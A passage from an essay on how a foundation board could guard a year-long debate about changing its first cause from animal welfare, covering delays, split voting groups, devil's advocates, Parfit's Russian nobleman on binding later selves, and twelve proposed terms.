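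Even then, the separation will be incomplete. Even according to the proposal, talk between rivals gives them an opening to compete. Each can manipulate the other and has a reason to get better at it first. They could think separately for a long time and meet again later, but they would learn less from each other and might come back as enemies. They could also agree early on which tactics to avoid. At that point neither side knows who will turn out stronger, so both have reason to want fair treatment for the loser.

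Another worry is that bad ideas may survive without competition. Communities that reason badly about practical matters tend to lose out to those that reason better, and a community sheltered from competition might never recover from its mistakes. A critic of the proposal suggests that people's present standards of argument spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to keep up. Without that pressure, the standards might drift at random. The critic expects failures of deliberation to lose more than half of the future's potential value, while the proposal's defender guesses about a fifth, though neither figure is based on data. Gloor adds that people who don't have to compete might adopt values they could never motivate themselves to act on in ordinary life. Shapiro also prefers competitive argument to deliberation, and cites John Stuart Mill's view that a clash of opinions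 leads people to more accurate beliefs.

But winning is a poor sign that a value is right, since slave-owning societies competed successfully for centuries. Competition is better at exposing mistaken beliefs about how the world works. The defender answers that people who deliberate carefully can look for choices that would make them lose to rivals, and then ask whether they still endorse those choices. The directors could ask whether a foundation with the new ranking could keep any staff or donors. If it couldn't, they should find out why before they go ahead, though the reason may only be that the new cause is unpopular.

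### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to wait. A six-month delay between the decision and the first payment protects against conviction that fades and against tired directors voting just to get the meetings over with. It does little against lasting influences, such as new friendships. It prevents few corrections, because a good argument should still seem good in six months, but it postpones all of them. If a correct new ranking would guide the budget for twenty years, waiting six months loses 2.5% of its benefit.

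Splitting the board into groups that hear the arguments in different orders protects against the effects of argument order and of one dominant personality. How much it helps depends on the voting rule. If the same c and k apply to each group independently, a single group raises the chance that the ranking is right from 80% to 82%, as before. Two groups that must both favour a change raise it only to 81.6%, because requiring both to agree blocks so many corrections. Three groups, any two of which can approve a change, raise it to 83.7%. If k is 0.1 instead, one group lowers the chance to 78%, while three groups raise it to about 82%.

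These figures hold only if the groups are independent. If an argument that misleads one group misleads them all, three groups are no better than one. Making the groups smaller also won't fix some problems with group discussion. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, reports that groups interpret information with more bias than individuals do and mostly discuss what every member already knows. Each director could therefore begin by telling her group something the others probably haven't heard.

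Choosing critics from different fields protects against the slant of any one field, and critics who disagree with each other will expose some of each other's tricks. But with five critics, each gets only about ten weeks of the year, and an argument that takes longer to explain will fail even if it is right.

Diversity also doesn't guarantee opposition. Manin imagines an assembly of people from very different backgrounds who all fear the same danger and are considering giving the police more power. Each finds a different reason in favour, and nobody mentions the drawbacks. Five critics from education, medicine and other fields could likewise each find a different reason to support the foundation's ranking, and none might mention its drawbacks. Manin concludes that deliberating bodies should require someone to argue the other side. The Catholic Church, for example, appointed a devil's advocate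 when it considered making someone a saint, to raise objections that others might not have raised.

Ancient Athens had similar arrangements. When someone proposed replacing a law, the Athenians elected five citizens to defend the existing one. They could also take a decision of the assembly to a court of ordinary citizens, who had to hear both sides even if nobody had opposed the measure the first time. Manin explains that Athens adopted these institutions after hasty decisions had harmed the city, especially in the Peloponnesian War. The foundation could appoint people to defend the present ranking throughout the year and hold a second hearing if the board votes to abandon it. However, a skilled defender will sometimes save a ranking that the board should have abandoned.

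A written record of the directors' current reasons protects against drift. People whose views have drifted tend to misremember what they used to think, and a director who reads her own account of why hens came first can check whether anyone ever answered her reasons. But people dislike contradicting what they have written, especially in public, so a record can also prevent them from correcting their views. The directors can reduce this effect by sealing the records until after the first vote.

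Finally, the directors can move the money in steps. Suppose they shift 10% of the budget in the first year, 40% in the second and all of it from the third. If the new ranking is right, the delay costs the better cause one and a half years' budget. If it is wrong and the directors notice within a year, they have misdirected only a tenth of one year's budget. But the foundation can reverse these steps only if it keeps people who know how to run a hen campaign. If it dismisses them all in the first month, the remaining 90% of the budget will not help much. Even a small schools programme will hire people who want it to grow, so the steps can themselves cause some drift.

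### Whether to bind a later board

All these safeguards restrict what a later board may do, and that board may resent them. Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

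Most people think that the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions for clouded judgement, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he made a friend promise to withhold, but the nobleman's mind is clear. Parfit suggests that his wife can still refuse him if she sees him as a different self from the young man she married, because the young man to whom she made her promise is no longer there to release her.

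Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had told the story earlier without the word "corrupted". The nobleman's justification depends on that word, because the arrangement itself protects whichever values came first. A landowner who feared becoming a socialist could have made the same arrangement to keep the peasants poor, and the reasoning about selves would have worked just as well.

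Beck (1989) also argues, in *Parfit and the Russians*, that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance, because on Parfit's view nobody can bind another self by a promise. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may no longer bind her. She may no longer be his wife, since marriage is also a promise and ends with the death of a spouse. Beck's more serious point is that selves change by degrees. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories and traits, so he keeps some right to release her from her promise.

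The directors can avoid part of this difficulty, because a foundation can lawfully bind its later boards and everyone who joins one knows it. This makes the commitment permissible, but the directors must still decide whether they should make it. Parfit argues elsewhere in the book that a rational person gives priority to the values she now accepts over those she expects to hold later. If she thinks she is growing wiser, she has in effect already made any change she can predict, much as van Fraassen's principle implies. If she expects her judgement to get worse, she should trust her earlier judgement. Many poets, for example, choose worse and worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. Parfit thinks neither expectation is more justified in general.

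The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives future values more weight. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. The present self may favour its own values somewhat, but it should also give some weight to the values of future selves, because they will live with the results, and perhaps to those of past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. He leaves the exact weights open.

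Suppose, for example, that the past and present boards would each value a permanent commitment to animals at 10 and an open future at 6, while a converted board would value the commitment at 2 and an open future at 10. If the converted board gets a weight of w and the other two share the rest, the weighted value of the commitment is 10(1 − w) + 2w, and that of an open future is 6(1 − w) + 10w. The directors should bind the later board only if w is less than a third.

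Giving every self equal weight rewards people for adopting values that are easy to satisfy. A board could do very well by coming to value whatever it already achieves. Pettigrew prefers to give more weight to selves whose values are close to one's present values, so a self that changes drastically counts for little. This suits someone who only wants to avoid betraying who she is now, but it is less suitable for directors who want whatever is best, because it discounts a large correction to the board's values as heavily as an equally large corruption. The directors should give a later board weight according to how it came by its values. The later board's approval can't show that it came by them well, since the change itself may have produced the approval, as Pettigrew notes about nudges (attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them).

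The directors therefore have good reason to bind the later board to a procedure, but little reason to bind it to the cause of animals. Like the nobleman, they can give someone else the power to refuse. That person should use the power only when something has impaired the board's judgement, as with the smoker, and the power should expire.

### Terms for the foundation

A board of nine directors could sign the following terms.

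1. The debate will decide whether reducing animal suffering remains the foundation's first priority. If it shows that a campaign doesn't work, the directors will move that campaign's money to a better one for animals at once, without the steps below.
2. Before the debate, each director will write down her ranking, her reasons, how confident she is and what would change her mind. A trustee whom both sides accept will keep these records sealed.
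3. The directors and critics will first hold a trial debate on factual questions whose answers the trustee knows. If the results suggest that the full debate would do more harm than good, they will change the format and try again.
4. The directors may protect up to three convictions, and will publish them. For each one, they must first write the opposing case well enough that a critic would sign it. Anyone may argue against a protected conviction, but no vote under these terms can overturn it.
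5. Five critics from different fields will receive a fixed fee. Their employers and funders may not receive redirected money for five years.
6. Three groups of three directors will hear the same arguments in different orders and will not discuss them with one another before voting. Two people from outside the board will defend the present ranking in every session.
7. The debate will end after twelve months, whether or not the directors feel ready. The ranking will change only if at least two groups vote for the same new one. Otherwise it will stand, and the board may hold another debate after three years.
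8. If the ranking changes, the directors will wait six months. They will then open the sealed records, ask the six questions about how they came to change their minds, hold a second hearing with both sides present, and vote again as a full board.
9. If the second vote confirms the change, 10% of the budget will move in the first year, 40% in the second and all of it from the third. The board will vote each year on whether to continue, and will keep enough experienced staff to restart the animal campaigns until the third year begins.
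10. The trustee may halt the process for up to a year if she finds threats, hidden payments, deliberate deception or the exclusion of opponents. She may not halt it because she dislikes the result.
11. The directors may change these terms only between stages, with three months' notice and the trustee's agreement.
12. The terms will expire after ten years, and the board of that time may write its own.
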